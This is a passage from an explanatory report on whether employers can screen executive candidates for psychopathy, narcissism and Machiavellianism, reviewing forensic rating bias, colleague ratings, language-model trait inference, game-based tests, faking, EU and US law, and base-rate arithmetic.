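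Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, with a difference of up to *d* = 0.85. A difference that large means the average prosecution expert scored an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts did. Some experts showed no sign of bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But the rest probably didn't realise they were biased. Pacific Standard reports that when the researchers later sent out the scores, the experts mostly thought other kinds of expert were the ones vulnerable to bias. For example, public employees suspected private practitioners.

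These experts never met the offenders, so the offenders could not have charmed them. Good files evidently don't keep an assessor's own loyalties from affecting a rating, and simpler tools may not either. An earlier comparison of opposing experts, cited by Olver and colleagues, found a gap of 0.78 for the Checklist and 0.34 for the Static-99, which assessors score from facts in the record. But the gap was 0.85 for another tool that also needs no interview.

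### Whether psychopathic offenders still talk their way out

The best-known evidence that psychopathic offenders can deceive the people who decide on their release comes from Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*. They reviewed the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons and found that psychopathic offenders were about 2.5 times more likely than others to be granted conditional release when they applied, despite having longer criminal histories. *Early release too easy for psychopaths* (Spears, 2010) reports that 90 of the men were psychopathic. The ratio was 2.43 for sex offenders and 2.79 for other offenders.

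Ratios like these can refer to odds or to probabilities. If 30% of the other applicants won release, 2.5 times the probability would mean that 75% of psychopathic applicants did, but 2.5 times the odds would mean about 52%.

Porter and colleagues think that psychopathic offenders persuade parole boards by acting convincingly, but the researchers worked from files and did not watch the hearings. Boards may also consider time served and completed treatment, and psychopathic applicants might have differed from others in both. The researchers looked at each man's whole release history, so men who reoffended and returned to prison may have had more chances to be released. Porter also told Spears that boards rely on reports from therapists and case managers, so if the offenders deceived anyone, it may have been the people who wrote those reports.

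*Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a study of 207 sex offenders in Massachusetts, found evidence against the idea that charm wins release. Factor 1 scores were unrelated to release decisions, though men with high scores should have been released more often if charm helped. Men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to be granted gradual release, which is hard to explain by charm. High Factor 1 scores counted against men who also had high Factor 2 scores. These men were at a specialist centre for dangerous sex offenders, where staff may have been harder to fool than in an ordinary prison.

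Courts provide a third kind of evidence. Among 546 people convicted of homicide in Finland between 1995 and 2004, those higher in psychopathy were more likely to leave the scene, deny responsibility, receive a reduced sentence and win an appeal. Their success in court could reflect skilful lying, but it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone believed them. A killer who flees may leave weaker evidence, and one who denies everything forces the prosecution to prove its case.

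Mistaken releases can lead to more crime. *Promoting a Safe Environment in Our Cities* describes a Canadian study in which about 80% of prisoners with high Checklist scores were back in trouble with the law within three years of release, compared with about 30% of those with low scores.

### Using the method on executives and officials

A board could not just give candidates the Checklist and apply the usual cut-off. Someone with the maximum score on all eight Factor 1 items would total only 16 out of 40 if no other items applied, whereas the men in Ismail and Looman's study averaged about 24. A highly callous and manipulative executive with a stable career and no convictions could therefore score well below that average.

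Using only Factor 1 would avoid this problem, but assessors agree less on its scores, and they usually predict less well. Olver and colleagues pooled recent studies of physical aggression in prisons and secure hospitals and found a *d* of 0.20 for Factor 1 and 0.52 for Factor 2. They also report an exception, in which Factor 1 predicted disciplinary reports among 385 prisoners and Factor 2 did not. However, that analysis controlled for previous violence and childhood conduct problems, which are much of what Factor 2 measures.

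Experts disagree about how far to trust even the total score. DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues, in *Death is different*, argue that nobody should use it to predict serious prison violence in death penalty cases. Olver and colleagues reply that it predicts misconduct in prison about as well as tools designed to do so. Hare, who receives royalties from the Checklist, is one of Olver's co-authors. Neither side's evidence covers abuse of power by someone in high office.

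A board could adopt the procedure more easily than the score. It could collect records before interviewing a candidate, ask about events that the records cover, and treat a serious contradiction as evidence in itself. It could also have two trained assessors score the candidate separately. It should consider who pays the assessors, too. A search firm that earns its fee only when the board appoints someone has a stronger interest in the result than the experts in Murrie and colleagues' study, who spent 15 minutes with a lawyer.

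The harder task is finding a substitute for the criminal file. The table suggests some possibilities.

| Trait | Records that might reveal it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Payroll records, degree certificates, audited accounts | They expose false facts but not false feelings |
| Manipulation | Lawsuits, regulators' findings | People who run large organisations get sued whatever their character |
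| Callousness | Interviews with former staff, formal complaints | Former staff may hold grudges or have signed confidentiality agreements |
| Irresponsibility | Bankruptcies, unpaid debts, expense claims | Honest businesses also fail |
| Failure to accept responsibility | Public explanations of past failures, compared with internal reports | Lawyers or press officers may have written the explanations |

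Police and courts compile a criminal file whether or not the offender cooperates. A wealthy executive has more control over the record, because they can settle a complaint privately to keep it out of court or pay a former employee to stay quiet. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of good conduct for a powerful candidate than for a junior one. An assessor who searches until something turns up will also find more on candidates they already distrust, so a board would need to search the same sources for every finalist.

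Paul Babiak and colleagues have rated corporate managers with the Checklist, but no study seems to have scored senior candidates using information from lawsuits, finances and former staff and then tracked their conduct in the job. Researchers could start with people appointed years ago. Assessors who did not know how each appointment turned out would score only the records available at the time, and the researchers would compare those scores with later findings of fraud, bullying or abuse of office.

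## Do colleagues and subordinates see what candidates hide?

Colleagues often notice things that candidates hide from an interviewer, and their ratings predict job performance better than candidates' self-ratings. But callousness seems to be one of the traits they see least well, and a single colleague's opinion is unreliable. Little is known about how honest colleagues are when their ratings decide someone's career.

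### Why colleagues might know better, or worse

Someone who has worked with a candidate for a year has seen them tired, criticised and short of time, while an interviewer sees an hour of their best behaviour. After a year, the good first impression a narcissist makes has usually faded. Colleagues also have less to gain from lying, since they aren't applying for the job, and they may notice faults that a narcissist sincerely denies.

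A friend may want to help the candidate, a subordinate may fear them, and a rival may want to harm them. Walker and MacCann found that informants can distort dark trait ratings about as much as candidates can. Colleagues see what a person does, but they have to guess why. A manager who helps a new recruit may be kind, or may want the recruit to owe them a favour.

Walker and MacCann describe research by Beckmann and colleagues in which informants rated people more favourably on all of the Big Five traits than those people rated themselves. Partners, friends and relatives gave more favourable ratings than people from work did. For narcissism and psychopathy, however, several studies found that people rated themselves more favourably than informants did.

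### How well other people's ratings predict performance

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which other people rated the personalities of more than 44,000 individuals. The table shows how strongly ratings of the Big Five correlated with job performance. All the figures are corrected for inconsistent measures of performance.

| Trait | Self-rating | One observer's rating | Both combined |
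|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .20 | .29 | .31 |
| Openness | .04 | .22 | .22 |
| Emotional stability | .11 | .17 | .19 |
| Agreeableness | .11 | .17 | .18 |
| Extraversion | .11 | .11 | .14 |

A single observer's ratings predicted job performance better than self-ratings on every trait except extraversion. For conscientiousness, adding the candidate's own rating to an observer's raises the correlation with performance only from .29 to .31. Still, the difference between the two sources is modest. With the observer correlation of .29, about 59% of people rated above average would be in the better-performing half of a workforce, compared with 56% for the self-rating correlation of .20.

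Connelly and Ones excluded studies in which the same supervisor rated both personality and performance, because a supervisor who likes someone might rate them higher on both. That left only six or seven samples for each trait, with fewer than 1,200 people.

Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, reached similar conclusions in a separate meta-analysis. Observers' ratings of all five traits predicted performance and improved on self-ratings, while self-ratings did not improve on observers' ratings. According to the University of Iowa (2013), observers' ratings were about twice as accurate as self-ratings across the 15 studies they analysed. The two meta-analyses came out within about a year of each other and probably share many of the same studies, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

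Knowing how someone behaves at work does not fully explain why observers predict job performance better than the person does. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality* tested this explanation with 291 people who rated 97 others. Even friends and acquaintances who knew the person only outside work made better predictions than the person did. Observers may just judge people more accurately than people judge themselves.

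### How many raters an employer needs

Two colleagues who rate the same person often disagree. Connelly and Ones found that the correlation between two colleagues' ratings ranged from .28 for emotional stability to .37 for extraversion. Averaging several ratings cancels out some of the differences between raters. If two raters' scores correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

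*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Colleagues' ratings of agreeableness correlate with one another at .29, so the average of five colleagues' ratings has a reliability of .67, and the average of ten has .80. Connelly and Ones likewise conclude that reaching .80 takes five raters when the trait is highly visible and the raters are the best informed, and nine or ten in more typical cases.

More raters would also improve predictions. Connelly and Ones estimate that the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance would rise from .29 with one observer to about .44 with five and .55 with an unlimited number. But averaging only removes errors that differ from one rater to another. If a candidate has charmed all ten colleagues, the average of their ratings will be reliable but too favorable.

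### Which dark traits other people see

These figures can't be applied directly to dark traits, because Connelly and Ones left out studies that measured only abnormal traits, and the outcome was performance, not misconduct. Most research on dark traits has examined how closely informants' ratings agree with people's own.

Miller, Jones and Lynam (2011) found the closest agreement between self-ratings and informants' ratings, in a study of 64 people from the community. Across three measures of psychopathy and their subscales, the typical correlation was .64. At that level, about 72% of the people whom informants rate above average also rate themselves above average. They found only modest signs that participants played down their own psychopathy, but the participants had no reason to.

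Agreement was lower in most other studies. In *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits*, Lowman, Patrick and colleagues (2021) review several of these studies and add their own from Italian prisons.

| People rated | Informants | Correlation with self-ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men in couples reporting partner violence | Their female partners | .31 to .62 |
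| Students | Their roommates | .36 to .54 |
| Students | Other students who knew them | .32 |
| Forensic psychiatric patients | Clinical staff | .23 to .45 |
| Prisoners | Case managers | .18 to .30 |

Partners and roommates generally agreed with people's self-ratings more closely than staff did. This fits Connelly and Ones' finding that intimacy improves accuracy more than frequent contact does. In their data, colleagues agreed with self-ratings only slightly more than strangers did. An employer may therefore learn less from a candidate's longtime officemate than from a close friend, though the friend is more likely to be biased.

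In the prison study, 49 case managers read short descriptions of three psychopathic traits and rated how well each fitted 322 prisoners. Their ratings agreed most with prisoners' self-ratings on disinhibition, or impulsiveness (.30), less on boldness (.26), and least on meanness (.18), which covers callousness and exploiting others. When Lowman and colleagues analysed the three ratings together, the link between the two measures of meanness was no longer statistically significant.

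Case managers may have had trouble telling a callous prisoner from an impulsive one. Their ratings of meanness and disinhibition correlated at .65, compared with .55 for the prisoners' own ratings. This would be a problem for a board trying to detect cold, controlled candidates, who have fewer outbursts for colleagues to notice. The study may understate what informants can see, though, because each rating was a single number from 1 to 7 and the researchers couldn't find out how well the case managers knew the prisoners.

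Informants may see things that people leave out of their self-ratings, and low agreement between the two doesn't show which is wrong. Self-ratings explained 22% of the differences between prisoners in self-reported drug and alcohol problems, and adding case managers' ratings explained about 4% more. Of the case managers' ratings, meanness contributed most. But the case managers also had access to prison files, so they may have learned about these problems there rather than from watching the prisoners.

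Case managers also tended to give bolder prisoners a better prognosis for returning to society, once the researchers controlled for meanness and disinhibition. The prisoners' own ratings of boldness did not predict a better prognosis. Confidence may therefore impress people even when they can see a person's criminal record.

### Could a skilled Machiavellian fool everyone?

One objection to using colleagues' ratings is that a skilled Machiavellian will always look harmless, because managing one's reputation is part of the trait. This is true by definition if "skilled" means "able to fool everyone", but an employer can't learn from it how many Machiavellians are that skilled.

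There are reasons to think few colleagues and subordinates are fooled. Manipulating people usually harms someone, and that person may notice. It also takes effort to seem kind to everyone for years, and an ambitious person gains little by charming people who can't help them. A Machiavellian who wants a promotion has to fool the people who decide on it, but perhaps not the assistant or the colleague whose work they took credit for.

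If each of ten colleagues has a 20% chance of noticing and reporting that a Machiavellian is manipulative, there is an 89% chance that at least one will do so. But if each also has a 5% chance of making the same complaint about a harmless person they dislike, 40% of harmless people will get at least one complaint. An employer who acts only on two or more complaints would catch 62% of the Machiavellians and wrongly suspect 9% of the harmless people. These figures assume that colleagues judge independently, and the employer would catch fewer Machiavellians if they had won over their whole teams.

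Connelly and Ones offer some evidence that errors in judging agreeableness come mostly from observers rather than from concealment. They had expected that people might hide their disagreeable behaviour, which would make the trait hard for everyone to judge. But observers probably judged it partly by how much they personally liked someone. This is encouraging, because averaging ratings can reduce errors that differ between observers.

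However, this analysis compared observers' ratings with self-ratings. If a Machiavellian deceived colleagues and also lied on the questionnaire, both ratings would look harmless, and their agreement would count as accuracy. Direct evidence on Machiavellians is also scarce. *Metaperception and the Dark Triad* (Maples-Keller, 2016) compared self-ratings with informants' ratings for all three triad traits, but described the research on whether people with such traits lack insight as limited.

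Ratings also can't reveal an intention that someone has not yet acted on. A patient Machiavellian may treat people well for years because their position depends on it, and colleagues would be right to rate that conduct as good. The danger would come if the person were promoted to a position where they no longer needed to please anyone.

### Psychopathic managers in seven companies

*Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010) is the best-known study of how companies see psychopathic managers. It covered 203 managers and executives whom seven companies had selected for management development programmes.

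Babiak, a consultant to the companies, scored each person on the Psychopathy Checklist. He drew on interviews, personnel files and performance appraisals, and he also watched people at work and talked to their colleagues. He consulted Hare when necessary.

Average scores were lower than in the general public, but nine of the 203 (4.4%) scored 25 or more (the usual cut-off is 30). With so few cases, the true share among comparable managers could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The participants' companies had also picked them for development, so the figure doesn't apply to executives in general. The Psychologist describes the study as perhaps the clearest support for the idea that psychopathy is more common in business, but describes the evidence as a whole as tentative.

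The study may also have missed managers who were ruthless but disciplined, because callousness and manipulation alone can't raise a Checklist score to 25.

Babiak and colleagues compared the Checklist scores with the companies' own assessments, including 360-degree ratings from each manager's superiors, peers and subordinates. Managers who scored higher on psychopathy received better ratings for charisma and presentation but worse ones for responsibility and performance. The Psychologist adds that high scorers tended to hold more senior positions.

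If these ratings are accurate, people at the companies had already noticed that these managers performed poorly, but the companies still selected them for development. An employer who combined all the ratings into one score could easily miss the pattern. For example, if psychopathy correlated at .30 with charisma ratings and −.30 with performance ratings, and the two ratings varied equally, their average would not correlate with psychopathy.

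The study has a serious weakness, however. Babiak had seen people's appraisals and spoken to their colleagues before he scored them, so a poor appraisal could have raised a manager's score for irresponsibility. Superficial charm is also one of the Checklist's items, which could account for part of the link with charisma. A stronger test would have used an assessor who didn't know what colleagues thought.

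### A questionnaire about other people's conduct

Few employers could assess every manager as thoroughly as Babiak did. He, Hare and colleagues developed a shorter alternative, the B-Scan 360, on which people rate someone else's psychopathic conduct at work. Such a questionnaire might include a statement like "Takes credit for other people's work" (an invented example).

To develop the B-Scan 360, the researchers asked large samples of people to rate their supervisors online, then analysed which statements people tended to answer in similar ways. This produced 20 statements in four groups, which broadly match four aspects of psychopathy on the Checklist: how people deal with others, their emotions, their lifestyle and their antisocial behaviour.

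The results show that the statements fit together as intended, but not that the supervisors with high scores were psychopathic. To show that, researchers would have to compare the ratings with independent assessments or later misconduct. An employee who hates their boss may also agree with every unflattering statement, which would make the answers consistent even if they were inaccurate. If each respondent rated a different supervisor, as seems likely, the study can't show whether two employees of the same supervisor would agree.

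There is also a version of the B-Scan that people fill in about themselves, but candidates would have the usual reasons to fake it.

### Superiors, peers and subordinates

People who flatter their superiors and bully their staff should get better ratings from their superiors than from their staff. Combining several viewpoints seems to help in general. Mount, Barrick and Strauss (1994), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Big Five Personality Factors*, found that personality ratings from supervisors, co-workers and customers all improved on self-ratings in predicting performance.

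Supervisors also seem to miss part of how managers perform. In research on managers, Big Five scores predicted performance 50% to 74% better when peers and subordinates, not just supervisors, rated it. Some of that improvement may come from having more raters.

Subordinates' ratings of personality are the least studied. Of the 263 samples that Connelly and Ones collected, one used ratings from subordinates, three from supervisors and six from co-workers. This is unfortunate, because subordinates have the best view of how someone treats people with less power.

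An employer could look for bullies by subtracting subordinates' ratings from superiors' ratings, but the result would contain a lot of random error. When two ratings vary equally, the reliability of the difference between them is:

(average of the two reliabilities − correlation between the ratings) / (1 − correlation between the ratings)

Suppose one superior's rating has a reliability of .30, the average of five subordinates' ratings has a reliability of .68, and the two correlate at .25. The difference between them then has a reliability of (.49 − .25) / .75 = .32, so about two-thirds of its variation is random error.

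A real difference might also have an innocent explanation. A manager who had to cut jobs may be popular with the board and unpopular with the staff without having bullied anyone. Someone who treats everyone badly would show no difference. Low ratings from several subordinates are therefore a better warning sign than the difference, but a large difference is still a good reason to ask subordinates for examples.

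The method would work worst with the most frightening managers. A manager with three subordinates can often guess who wrote an anonymous criticism. If all three give top marks out of fear, the difference disappears.

### When ratings decide a career

Michael Mount told the University of Iowa that applicants won't name referees who would criticize them, and that many employers give only bare facts in references. He left solutions to these problems to future research.

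It should help if employers choose the referees themselves. Suppose a candidate has 20 former colleagues and has treated four of them badly. A candidate who picks three referees will probably leave out all four. If the employer picks three at random instead, there is a 51% chance of reaching at least one of the four, and picking eight raises the chance to 90%. Employers would need staff lists to do this, and they could hardly contact people at the candidate's current workplace without revealing that the candidate wants to leave.

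Reaching the right people won't help if they are afraid to speak. A former subordinate may still need a reference from the candidate or expect to work in the same small industry. Someone moving into a more powerful post can do more harm to critics, so fear could make ratings least honest for the most important appointments. Employers could promise confidentiality and combine answers from many people, but a detailed account of an incident often reveals who gave it.

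Ratings that can end a career also give rivals a reason to lie. Suppose seven of ten colleagues honestly rate a candidate 2 out of 5 for ruthlessness, and three rivals agree to give a 5. The average rises from 2.0 to 2.9, but the median (the middle rating) stays at 2.0, so using the median would protect the candidate. It would also hide honest ratings from three colleagues bullied by a manager who was pleasant to everyone else, and the employer couldn't distinguish the two cases from the ratings alone.

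A Machiavellian might be especially good at organising such a campaign, so a system meant to keep manipulative people out could help them remove honest competitors. An employer can reduce this risk by asking raters to describe specific incidents, with dates and witnesses, and checking those accounts against messages and personnel records. Three people can easily agree to give the same low rating, but they would find it harder to invent a meeting when other people could say it never happened.

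## Can software infer dark traits from language and behaviour?

Software can detect weak signs of dark traits in what people write, but the evidence so far does not show that it can reliably identify the individuals who have them. It avoids the bias that can arise when colleagues rate someone to help a friend or remove a rival. But most programs are trained using questionnaires that people fill in about themselves, and researchers have hardly tested whether candidates can manipulate the programs' results.

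### How the programs learn

Researchers collect writing, speech, video or recorded choices from people who have completed a personality questionnaire. They then train a statistical model to predict each person's questionnaire score from this material. The model might learn that people with high psychopathy scores swear more. The researchers test the model on new people, because a model can look accurate on its training examples just by memorising them. They usually report the correlation between the predicted and questionnaire scores.

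Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, make the training step optional. An employer can paste in a candidate's essay and ask for a narcissism score. Researchers still check these scores against questionnaires.

A model trained on questionnaire scores inherits the questionnaire's faults. If some psychopathic people in the training sample deny their traits, the model learns to treat the way they write as a sign of low psychopathy. Testing it on new people won't expose the problem if some of them lie too, because researchers will count a correct high score for a liar as a mistake.

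Questionnaires are also imperfect measures, even when people answer them honestly. Among the offenders Watts and colleagues studied, psychopathy questionnaire scores correlated at .42 with ratings on the Psychopathy Checklist. If a model's predictions correlate at .25 with the questionnaire and capture nothing that the questionnaire misses, they will correlate at only about .11 with the Checklist (.25 × .42).

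Training on questionnaires has the advantage that people in the training sample can answer anonymously, with little reason to lie, and the employer never has to ask candidates about their own traits.

Researchers can also identify traits without questionnaires. *Latent Human Traits in the Language of Social Media* (Kulkarni, Kern and colleagues, 2017) derived a new set of traits from patterns in how people write on Facebook. These traits often predicted non-questionnaire outcomes better than questionnaire-based traits did. Researchers might similarly train a model to detect dark traits using records of misconduct, but the model would learn mainly about people who got caught.

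### What posts and essays reveal

Sumner, Byers and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Dark Triad Personality Traits from Twitter Usage*, made one of the first attempts to detect dark traits from social media. They compared the self-rated traits of 2,927 Twitter users with their profiles and language, and ran a public competition to build the best predictive model. They found some links between the traits and Twitter use, but warned that the models were unsuitable for judging individuals and might be more useful for tracking trends in large groups.

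A later Twitter model, which also analysed images, reached correlations of about .25 for all three dark triad traits. At that level, about 58% of people the model scores above average would also score above average on the questionnaire. Garcia and Sikström's *The dark side of Facebook* found that the posts of 304 Facebook users predicted psychopathy and narcissism, and that people who scored higher on these traits tended to write odder and more negative posts. The posts did not predict Machiavellianism, perhaps because Machiavellians are more careful about what they post.

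Most research on inferring personality with large language models covers the Big Five. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave Facebook posts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the models' scores correlated with users' self-ratings at .29 on average. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) found higher correlations with a chatbot that talked to people directly. When they instructed it to draw out relevant information, the correlations averaged .44 and ranged from .25 to .64. An employer may therefore learn more by asking good questions than by collecting old posts.

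The most favourable results come from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), in which seven commercial models scored people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-ratings about as closely as other people's ratings usually do, or more closely. Averaging the models' scores worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health. This is good evidence that personality shows in ordinary speech, but the study did not cover dark traits.

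Employers also can't assume that any chatbot will do as well. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* tested ways of scoring written answers to personality questions. Scores matched self-ratings more closely when researchers customised the model for the task, and uncustomised language models did worst.

Dark traits appear to be harder to infer than the Big Five. Bhandarkar, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *PsyTEx*, gave five language models texts by more than 1,100 people and asked them to score the writers on the dark triad and the Big Five. GPT-4o's typical error was 0.96 points for narcissism, 1.65 for Machiavellianism and 2.39 for psychopathy. Its errors for the Big Five ranged from 0.84 to 1.26.

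The psychopathy errors are suspiciously large. All five models had a typical error above two points, yet on a scale from 1 to 5, giving everyone a 3 would never be off by more than two. The models' scores and the questionnaire scores may have been on slightly different scales, in which case the models could have ranked people better than these errors suggest.

But Bhandarkar and colleagues found other signs of poor judgement in the models. Changing details such as the wording of the instructions altered roughly 20% to 40% of their decisions. When asked to find evidence of grandiosity, ChatGPT picked a passage in which someone described wanting to protect young people from eating disorders. Current models are much stronger and might avoid such mistakes, but a stronger model won't help if a text contains little information about the trait.

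In *Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity*, Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of dark traits in almost 57,000 comments by 114 Reddit users. The users also completed a dark trait questionnaire. One of its scales measures "successful psychopathy", its developers' term for a combination of Machiavellianism and primary psychopathy, the cold and controlled kind.

Users who scored higher on successful psychopathy were more likely to admit posting uncivil comments (*r* = .34). But no dark trait was significantly correlated with how toxic the comments were, or with any other language feature that Cerulli and colleagues measured. They also tried published formulas that estimate the dark triad from word use. The psychopathy formula's scores correlated at −.03 with successful psychopathy, perhaps because the formula is aimed more at impulsive psychopathy.

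Although the study covered many comments, it had few participants and could reliably detect only correlations of about .31 or more. It could easily have missed a link as weak as the .25 found on Twitter. The software was better at measuring conduct, as users who admitted to posting uncivil comments did write comments that were more toxic. An employer worried about how a candidate treats strangers online would therefore do better to read the candidate's comments than to infer personality from them.

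Comparisons with human judges are few, and their results are mixed. In a Czech study of 155 people, ChatGPT inferred the Big Five from short texts about as well as human raters did, but it rated people too favourably. In a Polish study, language models and mental health professionals assessed autobiographical accounts by people with personality disorders. The best models had an overall diagnostic score of 65%, compared with 44% for the professionals. But they nearly always missed narcissistic personality disorder, for which they scored 6.7 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 50 for the professionals. The researchers suggest that the models avoided the word "narcissism" because it is loaded. The study covered few cases and looked at a clinical disorder rather than a trait, but a tool that avoided the word in the same way would be useless for screening.

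### Games and behavioural tasks

A game can record what people choose instead of how they describe themselves. A Spanish research team added a measure of dark personality to a game called VASSIP, in which the player takes a job on a space base with a security problem. At several points, the player faces a difficult situation and picks one of three responses, which represent low, medium and high levels of dark personality. The game takes about 15 minutes and also includes ordinary Big Five questions.

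The team tested 12 situations on 395 workers in Spain and kept the five that worked best. Scores on the five correlated with the Short Dark Tetrad at .40 for sadism, .35 for Machiavellianism, .23 for narcissism and .19 for psychopathy. The game gives a single score, so an employer could not tell which trait a high scorer has. The next table compares how well the game and the questionnaire predicted misconduct the workers admitted to.

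| Measure | Misconduct against the employer (*r*) | Misconduct against colleagues (*r*) |
|---|---|---|
| Game, overall score | .20 | .18 |
| Questionnaire, Machiavellianism | .28 | .21 |
| Questionnaire, narcissism | .11 | .12 |
| Questionnaire, psychopathy | .36 | .27 |
| Questionnaire, sadism | .37 | .37 |

The game predicted misconduct less well than every questionnaire scale except narcissism. Once the researchers controlled for the Big Five, it no longer predicted misconduct. The comparison is a little unfair to the game, because differences in candour inflate the questionnaire's correlations with admitted misconduct. But the team chose the five situations using the same 395 people, so the game's correlations would probably be lower in a new group.

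The developers expect the game to resist faking because players are absorbed in the story and can't easily see which response looks best, but they did not test this. People who played before completing the questionnaire had slightly higher dark scores than people who played afterwards, which the developers take as a hint that games resist faking. The difference could equally mean that the questionnaire made people wary and they then chose nicer responses in the game, which would show that players can adjust their scores.

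In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks. Their 318 participants placed bets, competed with a computer for control of resources, and pumped up a virtual balloon that earned more money with each pump but could burst. In another task, they could lie to another person to earn more at that person's expense. They also judged moral dilemmas about harming people and completed a questionnaire about their own empathy.

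The researchers then tested how well all of this predicted people's scores on the Short Dark Triad. The table shows the results for the 277 people with complete data. Each percentage is the share of the variation in scores that the models predicted for people left out of the training.

| Trait | Differences predicted | Main predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 54% | Low self-rated empathy, being male, being younger |
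| Machiavellianism | 26% | Low self-rated empathy, approving of harm for a greater good |
| Narcissism | None | – |

The model used none of the behavioural tasks to get its seemingly impressive result for psychopathy. It mostly predicted one questionnaire from another, and a candidate who denies being callous on the first would also claim to be sympathetic on the second. For narcissism, the model did slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. People who lied for money tended to be a little more narcissistic, but that link was too weak to be useful.

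Machiavellianism is the only trait that a task clearly helped to detect. In moral dilemmas, people high in Machiavellianism were more willing to approve of harming someone for a better overall outcome. However, the dilemmas were hypothetical, so a candidate could easily give the gentler answer. Some people also approve of such harm on principle, without being manipulative.

### Could candidates fool the software?

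None of the people in these studies were applying for a job, so there is almost no direct evidence on faking. The closest is an experiment in which Bhandarkar and colleagues asked each language model to mark the passages in an essay that revealed a trait, deleted those passages, and had the model rate what was left. GPT-4o correctly rated 71% of highly conscientious writers as high in conscientiousness from the full essays, but only 15% after the deletions. The other models' ratings changed less, or changed less consistently.

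A candidate could presumably do the same by asking a chatbot which parts of an application essay sound arrogant or cold, then cutting them. Having the chatbot write the whole essay would be even easier, but the score would then describe the chatbot's style, as happens when a chatbot fills in a questionnaire. Candidates who use a chatbot only to fix their grammar might also unintentionally erase some of the information the software uses to infer traits. Researchers have yet to test any of this with dark traits and real applicants.

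Public posts give candidates even more control. PsyPost's *Can a 140 character tweet reveal psychopathic tendencies* noted at the time of the Twitter competition that people could avoid such analysis by changing their privacy settings. They can also delete old posts or pay someone to write new ones. An employer who treats a missing or spotless record as suspicious would penalise people who value their privacy.

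Some kinds of behaviour should be harder to fake, though the case for each rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Posts from ten years ago, for example, were probably written before the person had this job in mind. But the employer sees only the posts the person chose to leave up, and the person may have changed since writing them. Private messages are probably more candid, but an outside employer has no legitimate way to read them. A company choosing among its own managers may hold years of their emails, though managers who know software analyses them will write more carefully or phone instead.

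Software could also infer traits from live conversation. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) describes a system, tried with 363 people, that transcribes short online group discussions and has a language model rate the participants' personalities. Participants can't fully script a discussion because the others say unexpected things. But narcissists tend to do well in group discussions, and software that learned from human raters might reward their confidence, as the raters did.

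Experiments on honesty often offer people a few dollars for cheating. That works in research, but someone who wants a job that pays $200,000 a year will give up $20 to look honest. An employer can't offer a large enough reward for cheating on a test to compete with the job. Past sacrifices, such as losing a bonus by reporting a mistake, are more informative, and the employer may be able to check them. Even these would not rule out a patient Machiavellian who expected a reputation for honesty to be worth more than the bonus.

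### Fairness and the law

A tool can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Peters and Matz found that the language models inferred several traits more accurately for women and younger people. They suggest this could be due to the models' training data or to differences in how people present themselves online. If a tool is less accurate for older men, an employer using it will make more mistakes about them, even if their average score matches everyone else's.

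Average scores can also differ between groups. Men scored higher than women on the dark personality measure in VASSIP (*d* of about 0.6, calculated from the published averages), so an employer who rejected the highest scorers would reject more men. Men also described themselves as more sadistic on the questionnaire, so the difference doesn't prove that the game is biased. But the employer would still have to show that the scores predict something important about the job, which would be difficult with a measure that adds nothing to the Big Five.

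The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes software that evaluates job candidates as high-risk. Developers must document how the software works, control the quality of their training data and test its accuracy. Employers must tell candidates that they are using it and have trained staff oversee it. The Act exempts some software that performs only minor tasks, but never software that profiles people, so a tool that infers personality doesn't qualify. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so employers need to check which date applies.

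Since February 2025, the Act has also banned software that infers people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could affect video interview tools that treat an angry tone or a cold expression as a sign of personality, but probably not tools that analyse only a transcript. The EU's data protection law limits important decisions that a computer makes without meaningful human involvement.

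The United States has no equivalent national law, but some local rules apply. New York City requires employers who rely heavily on automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. The auditor compares results by sex, race and ethnicity but does not have to check whether the tool predicts anything, so software that assigned psychopathy scores at random would probably pass.

Tests for dark traits face another problem under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars employers from giving medical examinations before making a job offer. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that a psychological test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, counted as a medical examination because it could reveal mental disorders. Software advertised as able to detect psychopaths may therefore create a legal risk for employers that a test of ordinary personality traits would not.

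## How many dangerous candidates would pass a screening?

If few candidates are dangerous and those few can fake their answers, a screening is likely to miss more than half of them, and nearly everyone it flags will be harmless. It can still make appointing a dangerous candidate somewhat less likely. How much less depends on the test's accuracy and the base rate, the share of candidates who are dangerous.

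### Working out who gets through

From the base rate, the sensitivity (the share of dangerous candidates flagged) and the specificity (the share of harmless ones cleared), an employer can work out what a result means:

share of flagged candidates who are dangerous = base rate × sensitivity / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

share of cleared candidates who are dangerous = base rate × (1 − sensitivity) / [base rate × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × specificity]

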